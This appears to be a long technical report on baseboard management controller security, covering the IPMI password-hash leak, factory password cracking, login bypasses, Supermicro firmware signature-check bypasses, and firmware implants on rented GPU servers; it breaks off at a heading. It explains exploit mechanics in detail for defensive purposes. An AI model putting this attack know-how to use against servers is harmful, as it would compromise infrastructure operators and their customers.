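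This design also affects how a BMC stores passwords. Most systems keep only a one-way hash of each password, so someone who copies the database still has to guess the passwords. An IPMI controller needs the password itself to compute the code, so it has to store it in recoverable form. It can encrypt the passwords, but it then needs access to the decryption key. This is probably why NVIDIA's team found encrypted passwords next to their keys in AMI's firmware.

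The damage from a stolen password-encryption key depends on where the vendor keeps it. Moore found that Supermicro had built one key into its firmware, so anyone with the public firmware file could decrypt a password database exported from any controller in that product family. Lenovo protects the key with a security chip on each board, so a stolen key affects only one machine.

Vendors haven't patched the leak (CVE-2013-4786) because a BMC that withheld the authentication code would no longer follow IPMI 2.0, and ordinary clients couldn't complete a login. Administrators can disable logins without a username or a password by changing the BMC's configuration.

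Security researchers have known about these problems since January 2013, when Dan Farmer published the first findings. *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier on Security, 2013) summarizes them and notes that the IPMI specification allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space". In July, Rapid7 (2013), where Moore then worked, published his account of Farmer's research. Moore also added tests for the flaws to Metasploit, a widely used security-testing toolkit, and the US government issued an alert the same month. Academic researchers counted about 100,000 exposed controllers that year and judged roughly 40% of them vulnerable. Silicon UK's *Management Protocol Flaws Leave At Least 100k Servers Open For Hacking* quotes Farmer as saying the flaws were very hard to fix, partly because of "the permanent nature of the BMC on the motherboard".

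### How long a factory password lasts

A leaked hash does little harm if nobody can guess the password behind it. HPE gives each of its iLO controllers a different eight-character password, printed on a label, which is safer than one default for every server. Moore examined photographs of labels and cartons and found two patterns. Some passwords use only digits, while others draw on 34 letters and digits:

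10^8 = 100 million possible passwords

34^8 ≈ 1.8 trillion possible passwords.

One GPU can try every numeric password in seconds. There are about 18,000 times as many alphanumeric passwords, so a GPU that takes ten seconds to try the numeric ones would take about two days to try the alphanumeric ones.

Moore searched only the numeric set of factory passwords in full. The search found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations still using their factory password, all but six of them on internal networks. Among controllers for which Moore had an administrator's hash, the search succeeded on 669 of 7,816 from the older iLO 4 generation, one of 4,185 from iLO 5 and none of 2,342 from iLO 6. Newer controllers tend to have alphanumeric factory passwords, which Moore's search would have missed, so the lower rates don't show that owners of newer servers have changed their passwords.

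Lava's results suggest that the larger set of possible passwords doesn't protect these servers for long. Its researchers showed they could recover unique factory passwords from modern HPE and Supermicro hardware in an hour or less, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026). If the HPE passwords follow the pattern Moore found, trying every possible password in an hour requires about 500 million guesses a second.

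Updating the firmware wouldn't have helped these owners. Of the 694 controllers, 269 already ran the last version that HPE released for iLO 4. The passwords may have gone unchanged because 490 of the 694 were in blade servers, which administrators set up through a shared enclosure. Those administrators may never have had a reason to log in to each controller.

### New flaws in login and session code

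Other flaws let an attacker bypass the password. Moore lists 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Most are useful only to an attacker who already has a login, but four attack chains, on three vendors' firmware, give an attacker without a login administrator rights.

Several of the bypasses work because the BMC accepts login steps out of order. In a normal login, the client sends one message that names the user and a later one that proves it knows that user's password. Moore found firmware that accepted the proof from a client that had never named a user. The BMC then checked the proof against values left in its memory, which an attacker could predict. Other firmware let a client repeat the naming step after a session was open and gain privileges that the user didn't have.

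Firmware from three vendors accepted unprotected commands in sessions that had negotiated encryption. During login, the client and the BMC agree to encrypt their messages and protect them against alteration. Each later message has a header that indicates whether the sender applied these protections, and the BMC relied on the header without checking it against the agreement. An attacker could therefore insert an unprotected command into an administrator's session, and the BMC would run it with that administrator's privileges. The attacker needs the session number, which is sent unencrypted and which some BMCs assign in a predictable sequence. A similar mistake caused the MegaRAC bypass.

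Moore's history of the field, which lists only one other protocol-level discovery since 2013, is incomplete. *VU#163057*, thenote.app's copy of an earlier notice from the US vulnerability centre CERT/CC, describes BMCs from several manufacturers that failed to enforce the protection agreed at login.

When a vendor puts the same secret key in every copy of its firmware, anyone who extracts it from one copy can use it against all the other units. On one Huawei controller, a default key for the monitoring protocol SNMP gives full administrator rights, and resetting the administrator's password doesn't change that key. Moore also counted 13,669 devices that used a private encryption key available in published firmware.

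### OpenBMC and AI hardware

OpenBMC is a Linux Foundation project that server makers can adapt for their machines. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* describes it as the most widely adopted open-source BMC firmware. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let attackers bypass the login and raise their privileges. Moore's DEF CON slides had already outlined two of the OpenBMC problems. A login message can redirect an open session, and the BMC can check a login against a leftover default key. In 2021, Google's security researchers had reported an OpenBMC login bypass with the maximum severity score.

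Moore says that Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) use OpenBMC. TechSpot lists NVIDIA's OpenBMC-based systems among the products with login flaws, and Moore's table of attack results includes the BlueField-3. An operator who secures only the motherboard's BMC in a DGX B300 could therefore leave the BMCs on its two BlueField-3 cards vulnerable.

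There is much less evidence about hyperscalers. Moore gives no test results for their machines and no estimate of how many have the flaws. A company that builds OpenBMC without the network IPMI service wouldn't have the login bypass. Eclypsium points out that such differences between builds make flaws hard to track, and it examines separate versions from IBM, Intel and Supermicro. As with MegaRAC, customers depend on each company to release its own fix.

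### What the language models did

Moore's team used language models throughout the study. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, the models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text). They wrote 161 million of these and read the rest, much of it repeatedly.

The team unpacked 282 firmware versions, decompiled much of the machine code, and used several models to search the same files for flaws. The researchers tried to disprove each lead, tested the ones they couldn't disprove in emulators or on physical servers, and measured how common the flaws were on real networks. Measuring how common they were used half of all the tokens, while firmware analysis and exploit development together used 11%.

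In one experiment, the team gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, in which it was tracking 12 possible weaknesses. All eight models reported the same six, but two others were each reported by only one model. Agreement between models therefore helps filter out false alarms, but relying on it alone would discard some real flaws. Some models also overstated problems or described checks that weren't in the code, so the team rated severity by hand.

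Besides the 123 confirmed findings, the team recorded 396 failed experiments, which shows how much of the work went into ruling out plausible leads. The two counts don't give a success rate, because one finding may take several experiments. Because the physical tests covered nine servers from two vendors and the findings cover 31 vendors, many findings must rest on emulation, code analysis or network scans. Moore had drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors by the time of the talks, and Kerner reported that most of the flaws were still unpatched.

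### Whether isolation is enough

Experienced operators reply that nobody should be able to reach these interfaces from outside. In August 2013 a member of the North American Network Operators' Group asked its mailing list whether anyone was "stupid enough" not to put them behind a firewall. Official advice is similar today. Help Net Security reported in *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) that the Dutch cybersecurity centre recommended a separate management environment in April 2026, after Cisco disclosed a flaw that let attackers change passwords on its controllers.

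The advice is sound, and an isolated BMC is much harder to attack than one on the internet, but many controllers have little protection once an intruder is inside the network. Of the 72,996 devices in Moore's internal sample that answer IPMI, 84.7% leak a password hash. These devices are 47.4% of the whole internal sample, compared with 24.5% of internet hosts after removing the decoys. Moore suggests that the internet figures have a survivor bias, because attackers constantly probe exposed machines and the weakest may already be offline or fixed.

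Before the study, an intruder could have taken over 8.3% of the internal devices without any credentials. With the new flaws, that share rises to 29.2%, without counting passwords that the intruder could crack from a leaked hash. The devices themselves hadn't changed, only what Moore knew about them. (The DEF CON slides give a starting figure of 12%, probably because they also count default and weak passwords.)

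These numbers establish that many operators depend on isolation alone, but they don't measure how often isolation fails. runZero's customers aren't a random sample of organisations, and Moore doesn't report where on each network the scanner ran. A scanner inside a well-protected management network would find the same flaws as one on an ordinary office network, though the risk would be very different.

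That isolation can fail by accident. On many servers, the BMC shares a network port with the host, so it is subject to firewall rules that suit the server's ordinary traffic. According to Kerner, a configuration reset can make a BMC request a new address on whatever network the shared port uses. Moore said the controllers were on the public internet because "someone messed up". Kerner also reports that some affected machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login with no password.

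Other software may need a path into the management network. Ironic, the part of the OpenStack cloud system that prepares physical servers for users, sends commands to their BMCs. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that a user with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send commands reserved for system administrators to that server's BMC. A firewall wouldn't have stopped this, because the commands came from a machine with legitimate access.

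### Recommended controls

Moore's first recommendation is to turn off IPMI wherever the platform allows it and use only Redfish. This ends the hash leak and blocks the new attacks on IPMI's network login. It doesn't make the controller safe, because Redfish has its own flaws, such as the MegaRAC bypass. Redfish also answered on 84,765 of the internet hosts, about twice as many as IPMI. Operators still need to install updates, and Moore advises them to restrict which addresses can connect to Redfish.

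Where IPMI has to stay on, each device should have its own username and password. IPMI 2.0 allows passwords of up to 20 characters. A random one of that length, drawn from the same 34 characters as HPE's factory passwords, has about 4 × 10^30 possibilities. Trying them all at 500 million guesses a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. A strong password can therefore make the leaked hash useless to an attacker, even though no patch exists, but it doesn't help against flaws that bypass the login.

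Moore also recommends disabling the internal channel through which the host can control the BMC without a password. Each BMC should have a dedicated network port instead of sharing the host's. Putting each controller on its own virtual network, where the equipment allows, prevents an intruder who takes over one BMC from attacking the next directly. For controllers that operators can't isolate completely, runZero advises allowing access only through a VPN or a dedicated management network and monitoring every remaining route. InfoQ adds that organisations should make one team responsible for BMC security, because the infrastructure and security teams may each assume the other is handling it.

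## Supermicro firmware updates that passed a faulty signature check

An intruder with an administrator's login on a BMC can upload new firmware to it. The BMC's signature check is supposed to reject firmware the manufacturer didn't approve. On many servers made by Supermicro, a large supplier of GPU machines, the check could accept altered firmware that carried a genuine Supermicro signature. The company needed three rounds of fixes, issued between January 2025 and January 2026, to correct the check.

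Supermicro credits Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team with discovering the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237. Binarly, a firmware security company, then found a way to bypass the fix.

### How the BMC checks an update

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the procedure that Binarly found on Supermicro's boards. The BMC first takes a public key from the running firmware on its own flash chip and the signature from the uploaded file.

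It then reads a table in the uploaded file. The table gives the position and size of each region of the firmware, such as the bootloader, which starts the controller, and the kernel, which is the core of its operating system. On some boards the table also marks which regions Supermicro signed. The BMC joins the signed regions end to end and computes one hash, usually with the SHA-512 function:

digest = H(region 1 ‖ region 2 ‖ … ‖ region n).

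Finally, the BMC uses the public key to check the signature against this digest. If they match, it writes the image to flash, and the new firmware runs from the next restart.

An attacker can defeat this check without breaking the hash function or the signature scheme, because the table that specifies what the BMC should hash is in the same file the BMC is supposed to check.

### A manifest and three regions

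Suppose a much simpler firmware file has a table, called a manifest, and three regions. The device always runs the code in region 1, then the code in region 2. Region 3 is spare space.

| Part of the file | Genuine update | Altered update |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hash regions 1 and 2 | Hash regions 1 and 3 |
| Region 1 | Genuine bootloader | Genuine bootloader |
| Region 2 | Genuine operating system | Attacker's operating system |
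| Region 3 | Empty | Genuine operating system |

The device computes H(genuine bootloader ‖ genuine operating system) for both files, so the same signature is valid for both. But after the altered update, the device runs the attacker's operating system from region 2. The check confirms only that the signed code is somewhere in the file.

CVE-2024-10237 worked this way. Supermicro had put the table inside a signed region, which should have protected it, but the BMC searched the file for the table and used the first one it found. An attacker could put a new table ahead of the genuine one, which could be moved to spare space and still count towards the hash. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) describes a test in an emulator in which altered firmware passed the check and ran Binarly's own program.

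The device needs to take the list of regions to hash from something it already trusts. The simplest way is to write the regions' positions into the running firmware. In the example, a device that always hashes regions 1 and 2 would reject the altered update whatever the manifest listed. Binarly found one Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, that works this way and isn't affected by the flaw. A manifest can also be safe if the device first verifies a signature over it and then uses that same copy. Supermicro's second round of fixes failed because the BMC could read one copy and hash another.

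### Three rounds of fixes

| Flaw | What an attacker could still control | Reported by Binarly | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | Which regions the BMC hashed | Found by NVIDIA | January 2025 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | Which table the BMC read | 29 May 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | Which regions the BMC hashed, on other boards | 29 May 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-12006 | Which copy of the table the BMC hashed | 16 October 2025 | 17 January 2026 |
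| CVE-2025-12007 | The same, on other boards | 16 October 2025 | 17 January 2026 |

The first fix required the table's regions to be at approved positions and let only certain ones count as signed. But the BMC still searched for the table and used the first one it found. Binarly showed that a substitute table could describe all the genuine code as one approved region, which left the bootloader's real position outside the hash. This bypass was assigned CVE-2025-7937.

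CVE-2025-6198 affects boards that keep the table at a fixed position, such as the X13SEM-F. An attacker couldn't add a second table but could rewrite the existing one. Supermicro's January 2025 bulletin had listed the X13SEM-F as fixed in version 01.03.38, yet Binarly's attack worked on the later version 01.03.47. The bulletin also covered two memory errors in the update code, so version 01.03.38 may have fixed only those errors on that board.

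In the second round, Supermicro required the table to be at a fixed position on both kinds of board and some entry in the table to cover that position. The BMC still didn't check that the table it read was the one it hashed, so an attacker could put an altered table in the required place and have the BMC hash the genuine one, stored in spare space. On the X12STW-F, the board Binarly used to test the bypass, Supermicro had also removed the restrictions from the first round. Binarly reported the new bypasses a month after Supermicro announced the fixes.

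Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the third round of fixes solves the problem. On the X12STW-F, the table that the BMC reads must now also be the one it hashes. On the X13SEM-F, the permitted entries prevent any important part of the firmware from being moved without changing the hash. This is better evidence than a vendor's assurance, since Ivanov had broken both earlier fixes, but he examined only two boards and Supermicro's bulletin covers more than a hundred.

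### What the hardware root of trust missed

Supermicro advertises that the X13SEM-F's BMC has a hardware root of trust, which should stop unapproved firmware from starting even if it gets past the update check. Binarly tested this on a physical board by changing a small part of the kernel and installing the altered image. Output from the board's debugging pins showed that the altered kernel started.

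The root of trust had worked correctly. At each start it checks the bootloader, which Binarly had not changed. Nothing then checks the kernel, so the update check was the kernel's only protection. The later bypass, CVE-2025-12007, had the same result.

A root of trust that checks the bootloader should detect the kind of change CVE-2025-7937 allowed, if it is turned on. Binarly found it turned off on the X12STL-F, although the board's management chip supports it. With physical access to that board, the researchers could run unapproved firmware by writing directly to the flash chip.

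Binarly had previously reported that Supermicro used test keys for some start-up checks. Supermicro replied in part that other code authenticated the firmware image with the company's production keys. CVE-2025-6198 was a flaw in that code.

### Access and persistence

To use these flaws directly, an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or the host's operating system, which a cracked password or login bypass could provide. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) points out that an attacker with no account on the server could instead trick a legitimate administrator into installing an altered file.

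The malicious code is stored in the BMC's flash chip, so it survives a reinstallation of the host's operating system. It may also survive a BMC update, because the altered firmware would install that update. The altered firmware could also replace the stored public key, which is part of the firmware, and then reject Supermicro's genuine updates.

Exploiting these flaws requires administrator access to the BMC, which already lets an attacker do serious damage without touching the firmware. Supermicro scored the flaws at 7.2 out of 10 largely because they require such high privileges. The same formula gives 9.8 if no privileges are needed. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-6198, includes an assessment by CISA. CISA lists no known exploitation and judges that the attack can't be automated, unlike the MegaRAC one, but rates its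 potential effect as total.

The objection is fair about the immediate damage, but altered firmware is hard to see and remains even after an owner discovers the stolen login, changes the password and deletes any new accounts. In addition, only administrators can upload firmware, so if an administrator's login were reason enough to accept a file, Supermicro wouldn't need to sign its updates. The signature also protects an honest administrator who has downloaded a bad file.

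Supermicro treats administering a BMC and running arbitrary code on it as different levels of access. In June 2026 it disclosed CVE-2026-3820, a flaw that let an administrator run commands on the BMC by putting special characters in its email settings. Hoang Bui found the flaw with the red team at CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, which attacks CoreWeave's own systems to find weaknesses. CVE-2026-3821 followed a month later. Eclypsium found this second flaw, which allows code execution from an account with few privileges. Lutra Security's *Supermicro SMASH service contain an Arbitrary code execution issue* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8.

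Flaws like these could weaken the repaired update check. On the X13SEM-F, the original check ran in a protected environment separate from the BMC's ordinary operating system. But Supermicro put the January 2026 additions in the ordinary system, and Ivanov warns that an attacker with full control of that system could bypass them. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack, and neither 2026 bulletin lists the X13SEM-F.

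An attacker with that much control may also be able to write to the flash chip without using the update procedure. The objection is partly right in that case, because even a perfect update check wouldn't help. The owner would need a start-up check that covers the kernel as well as the bootloader.

### Where anti-rollback helps

In 2025 tests of the X13SEM-F, Binarly found that the BMC accepted old firmware. It allowed a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, and after the second round of fixes it still accepted 01.03.47, the version on which Binarly had first demonstrated CVE-2025-6198. Such downgrades would let an intruder undo a fix, and anti-rollback protection is meant to block them.

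Supermicro's *Security Center* lists anti-rollback among the security features of its recent server families, with a note that some features may not apply to all products. Any such protection on this board didn't cover the BMC versions that Binarly tried.

Anti-rollback wouldn't have stopped the bypasses themselves. CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-12006 both worked on what was then the newest firmware for the X12STW-F, so the attacker didn't need to install an older version. An altered file could also carry the current version number. A minimum version helps only if the device reads the version number from data the signature covers, and a faulty check may let an attacker change that data too.

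The January 2026 fixes block downgrades to vulnerable versions on both boards that Ivanov tested, but only as a side effect. Supermicro moved parts of the firmware to new positions, and the stricter check rejects older files because their parts are in the old positions. If a flaw turns up in the January version and a later version keeps the same layout, the position check alone won't stop an attacker from reinstalling the January version.

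Ivanov recommends changing the signing keys as well. The new firmware uses the same public key as the old, so signatures on the vulnerable versions remain valid. With a new key, the BMC would reject those versions whatever their layout. Supermicro would first have to deliver the new key in an update signed with the old one.

Old firmware can also bring back flaws in other parts of a server. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD's security processor that an attacker with physical access could expose again by restoring firmware from before a 2024 patch.

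### Affected servers and the fixes available in 2026

In January 2026 Supermicro listed 39 products affected by CVE-2025-12006 and 84 affected by CVE-2025-12007, nearly all of them motherboards. Binarly had earlier scanned its firmware collection and found hundreds of products affected by the original group of flaws. The counts may differ partly because several server models can share a motherboard.

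The lists include boards for large GPU servers. Supermicro's *SuperServer AS -8126GS-TNMR* describes an AI training server with eight AMD MI325X GPUs and one of these boards, the H14DSG-OD. Another, the X14DBG-LC+, supports NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, according to Supermicro's *X14DBG-LC+ (For SuperServer Only)*. A third, the X14DBG-LC, supports the newer B300, the GPU in the DGX server described earlier, according to Supermicro's *X14DBG-LC (For SuperServer Only)*. Supermicro had already named all three boards in September 2025 as affected by CVE-2025-6198.

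Supermicro has published a fixed version number for every product on the January lists, though it says in the same bulletin that it is still "testing and validating affected products". Two boards from the September bulletin, the X11DPT-BR and the H12DSG-CPU6-TI036, don't appear in January's. Supermicro doesn't say whether they are unaffected by the later flaws or still waiting for a fix. The company says it knows of no malicious use of any of these flaws.

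Owners of some boards have to install two updates, a transition version of the firmware and then the final one. Supermicro doesn't explain why, but older firmware may be unable to accept the new layout. The CoreWeave flaw then required another update on some of the same boards. An owner of the X14DBG-LC who followed every bulletin would have updated its BMC in September 2025, January 2026 and June 2026.

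Binarly advises owners to download firmware only from Supermicro and compare the file's hash with the published one before installing it. This protects against altered downloads, even if the server still has the faulty check. It doesn't stop an intruder who uploads a file directly, so owners still need the January 2026 firmware or later.

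## Firmware implants and rented bare-metal servers

Many GPU clouds rent out servers as bare metal, which gives the customer the whole physical machine and full control of its operating system. With a virtual machine, the usual alternative, the provider's software stays between the customer and the hardware. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report on newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, notes that the leading AI labs take their clusters as bare metal.

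The attacks on Supermicro's update check needed administrator rights on the BMC or the host. A bare-metal customer has those rights on the host as soon as the rental starts, and on many servers can use them to control the BMC without its password. A customer could alter the firmware, cancel the rental and leave the change in place for the next customer.

### Routes between the host and the BMC

| Route | Direction | What it allows | Ways to close it |
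|---|---|---|---|
| In-band IPMI channel | Host to BMC | Adding administrators, changing passwords, updating firmware | A BMC setting, on platforms that have one |
| HPE's own host channel | Host to BMC | Full administration through Redfish | Blocking the host's driver, which a customer can undo |
| Memory bridges in the BMC chip | Host to BMC | Reading and writing the BMC's memory | BMC firmware, sometimes with side effects |
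| Virtual keyboard and boot media | BMC to host | Typing at the console, starting the host from a chosen image | No reliable way if the BMC itself is compromised |
| Direct memory access | BMC to host | Reading and changing data in use on the host | Host settings, on some servers |

An IPMI command sent over the network has a login session, but one sent from the host over the internal link does not. Moore found that OpenBMC treats every command on that link as an administrator's unless the server's maker turns on an optional filter. Lenovo lets owners choose the privilege level for these commands. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that, without a login, the signature check on new firmware is the only barrier to running code on the BMC.

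Moore advises turning the channel off and blocking the host operating system's drivers for it. Blocking the drivers achieves little on a rented server, because the customer controls the operating system and can load them again. The provider has to close the channel from the BMC's side.

In the other direction, NVIDIA's team used the BMC's remote console to change the host's start-up options, which gave them the host command shell described earlier. On Dell servers the BMC also supplies virtual disks containing code that the host runs before its operating system loads.

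Some BMCs can read the host's memory directly. HPE's iLO 4 has a 16-megabyte window onto it, and in 2019 researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. According to Moore, this is harder on Supermicro's controllers, where an attacker has to change protection settings and restart the host. Even then, the host can block the access with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach.

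### Pantsdown, January 2019

*CVE-2019-6260* (January 2019) disclosed that software on the host could read and write the whole memory of two common BMC chips, ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500. It credits Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, Jeremy Kerr, Russell Currey and Stewart Smith with discovering the flaw, nicknamed Pantsdown.

ASPEED deliberately built the circuits responsible for the flaw, called bridges, into its chips. They let engineers rescue a BMC during development, or the host run the BMC's hardware when the BMC has no firmware. Several are on at power-up and stay on until firmware turns them off. The flaw affected servers with BMC firmware from OpenBMC, AMI and Supermicro.

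An administrator on the host can use a bridge to write directly to the BMC's flash chip, bypassing the normal update procedure and its signature check. An attacker can also replace the password hash in the BMC's memory with the hash of a password they chose, then log in normally.

The bridges can be difficult to close. The setting that disables one of them blocks only writes, so the host can still read the BMC's memory. Blocking reads too requires disabling a larger group of functions, including the host's control over its serial ports and wake-up events. One type of BMC reset also reopens every bridge that is on by default, and these stay open until the firmware closes them again. OpenBMC left it to the maintainers of each server platform to adopt the fix, because some designs use a bridge for legitimate work.

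IBM wrote a program that opened these routes from ordinary software on the host. The disclosure named leased bare-metal servers as exposed, but it didn't describe an attack on a cloud or any criminal use. The engineers had not examined other chips.

In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly report that the flaw was still present in some of the Quanta servers Cloudflare was running, because only some firmware versions had the fix. Cloudflare patched the servers and found no malicious activity. However, its BMC logs may not have been able to show whether an attack had occurred, since Moore notes that an attacker using a bridge never opens a BMC session.

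### Cloudborne, February 2019

By September 2018 Eclypsium had tested whether a firmware change would survive a server's return to a cloud provider. Its researchers rented a Supermicro server from IBM's SoftLayer service, confirmed that the BMC had the latest firmware and noted the serial numbers. They then flipped one bit in a comment in one of the firmware's text files and installed the altered firmware. The change served only to mark the machine. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC.

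After giving the server back, the researchers requested others until they received the same one again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account, but the flipped bit was still there. The root password was also unchanged, and the BMC's logs had survived, which could reveal one customer's activity to the next.

The test showed that IBM had not rewritten the BMC's firmware between customers. Eclypsium didn't install working malware or access anyone else's data, and it reported the result for a single machine. It had chosen a data centre with few servers of that model to improve its chances of renting the same one again. An attacker wouldn't need to get the server back, but would have little control over who rented it next. Eclypsium said the weakness was common to many cloud providers, but the test covered only IBM's service.

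Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018 and published it under the name Cloudborne on 26 February 2019. IBM rated it low severity, but Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, arguing that a BMC's modest processor doesn't limit its access to the host. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access on the morning of publication, despite reports that IBM was now reflashing returned servers. IBM's new process may have failed, or it may not have reached that machine yet.

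### iLOBleed, December 2021

On 28 December 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers. Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The attackers had set the implant to erase the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would lose everything again.

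The implant also blocked firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install one, it faked the upgrade and then displayed the new version number, but the outdated login page revealed the infection. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's picture of an infected controller that displayed version 2.55 but still had the login page of version 2.30, which HPE had since redesigned.

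HPE (2022) told customers that it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was unaffected. In the HPE support forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), an Amnpardaz employee disagreed that patched servers were safe. An implant already in place would fake the update. On a clean server, an attacker could reinstall the old firmware, infect it and then appear to upgrade it, because iLO 4 allowed downgrades. iLO 5 could block downgrades, but only if the server's owner had turned that protection on.

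The two accounts are compatible because HPE's 2017 update closed the flaw but couldn't remove an existing implant or prevent a downgrade. The employee said Amnpardaz had also seen attacks on the firmware of iLO 5 servers, though it had found the implant only in iLO 4.

iLOBleed is strong evidence that attackers have used BMC implants against real organisations, but nearly everything known about it comes from Amnpardaz. SecurityWeek reported that the targets were in Iran and that the company had shared nothing else about the victims. Nobody had established who the attackers were or how they first got in, and neither news report connects the implant with rented servers.

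### Cleaning a server between customers

After Cloudborne, Eclypsium advised providers to check returned servers for altered firmware, rewrite the boot and BMC firmware, delete the logs and change the BMC's passwords. Since iLOBleed, a provider also has to make sure that the BMC's existing firmware doesn't control its own replacement.

Infra Controller is NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal servers in GPU clouds. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as one of the software's design principles. Under NVIDIA's published procedure, when a customer leaves, the software restarts the host from a separate cleaning image, erases the drives, resets the InfiniBand network devices and checks that the host is set to overwrite its memory. If the drives fail to erase, the server can't go to another customer.

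The treatment of firmware is less thorough. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* tells operators to verify that the host and BlueField cards have the site's standard firmware version. Rewriting the firmware is a manual step for sites whose policy requires it. A version check alone would probably have missed the bit Eclypsium flipped, which was in a comment, and iLOBleed could report a false version.

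NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* adds "firmware integrity revalidation" to the list but doesn't explain how it works. The software can also use measured boot to check for changes to the host's start-up code. That check is off by default, and an operator can set it to record a mismatch without keeping the server out of use.

Reflashing takes time that a provider could otherwise sell. At the update times given earlier for a DGX B300, reflashing both trays would leave eight GPUs idle for 46 minutes, or about six GPU-hours. That is 0.1% of a one-month rental, but about three quarters of a one-hour rental. Providers with short rentals therefore have the strongest reason to skip reflashing, and they have the most customers using each machine.

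### Closing the in-band channels

A provider can reduce the need for cleaning by denying customers access to the BMC. NVIDIA's *Overview* says Infra Controller disables the host's internal connection to the BMC, for example with Dell's lockdown setting, and blocks the host from reaching the BMC over the network. Customers who need the server's text console get it through a separate service that checks who is renting the machine.

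A newer version of this answer, in NVIDIA's *FAQs*, says only that the software hardens access "where the platform supports" such controls. An operator with several brands of server would have to check each one. Disabling the IPMI channel does not close a Pantsdown bridge, because the bridge is a different circuit.

BlueField network cards need the same attention. Providers use the processors on these cards to keep customers' networks apart. In the default mode, which NVIDIA calls host-trusted, an administrator on the host can reach those processors through a link called RShim and install a new operating system on the card. NVIDIA assumes that this administrator works for the provider, but on a bare-metal server the administrator is usually the customer.

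NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode, which disables RShim and restricts firmware changes from the host. Nanos and colleagues had checked only a handful of providers when they found at least one host with the link still open. Reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't alter the card, so a customer's changes to the card would remain. The researchers recommend rewriting the card's software and firmware between customers.

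The card has a built-in way to do part of this. The *Miscellaneous* section of NVIDIA's BlueField documentation describes restoring a card from clean copies of its boot and network firmware stored on the card's own BMC. This would be much less reassuring if a customer had altered that BMC.

### AWS Nitro and Google Titan

Amazon and Google have designed their own hardware to protect firmware from the host. In Amazon's Nitro servers, separate cards handle networking, storage and management. A security chip on the motherboard controls access to the flash chips that hold firmware, so a bare-metal customer can't rewrite the firmware from the host. Amazon says this chip also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the main processors and can block that connection, which means Nitro isolates the BMC rather than removing it.

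Google's Titan chip checks firmware from outside the component that runs it. It sits between the flash chip and the first part of the server to start, which may be the BMC, and verifies the firmware's signature before letting the machine boot. A check like this could have caught Eclypsium's flipped bit if it covered the part of the firmware containing the altered file. Checking the bootloader alone isn't enough, as the Supermicro root of trust showed.

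These descriptions come from the companies that built the systems. Smaller GPU clouds mostly buy servers from manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell, and have to rely on whatever root of trust those servers include and on cards such as BlueField.

### What GPU clouds do in practice

The best recent evidence comes from the SemiAnalysis tests, which covered 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. Nanos and colleagues found management networks that customers could reach. They also describe providers that have no automated system for installing firmware and operating systems and pass machines from one customer to the next without rebuilding them. In every case the provider confirmed a fix or the testers verified one.

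The report doesn't say how many of the 25 had either problem, or name most of them. Moore's slides mention that bare-metal providers disable the in-band channel, but don't name the providers. NVIDIA's guide for cloud companies lists BMC lockdown and cleaning between customers among Infra Controller's features, but says the software is optional. These sources don't show how many GPU clouds rewrite firmware between customers, or whether they do so for drives, network cards and GPUs as well as the BMC.

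Customers can do less about this than they could in 2019. Eclypsium advised them to inspect the firmware of a newly rented server and to consider rewriting it themselves, but they cannot do that if the provider has properly closed the routes to the BMC. They then have to trust the provider about the state of the BMC, unless the server can supply signed evidence through attestation.

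## The 2026 network-boot flaw in shared UEFI code

When a GPU cloud prepares a server for its next customer, it often loads the operating system over the network. On 22 October 2026 TianoCore, the open-source project that maintains EDK II, disclosed a flaw in the code that many servers use to do this. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, let an attacker on the network run code without a password before the server's operating system loaded. TianoCore rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

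The flaw had been in EDK II since April 2008. AI models at Google and Anthropic each found it in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that most of the world's server vendors and data centres use the affected firmware.

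### How a server boots over the network

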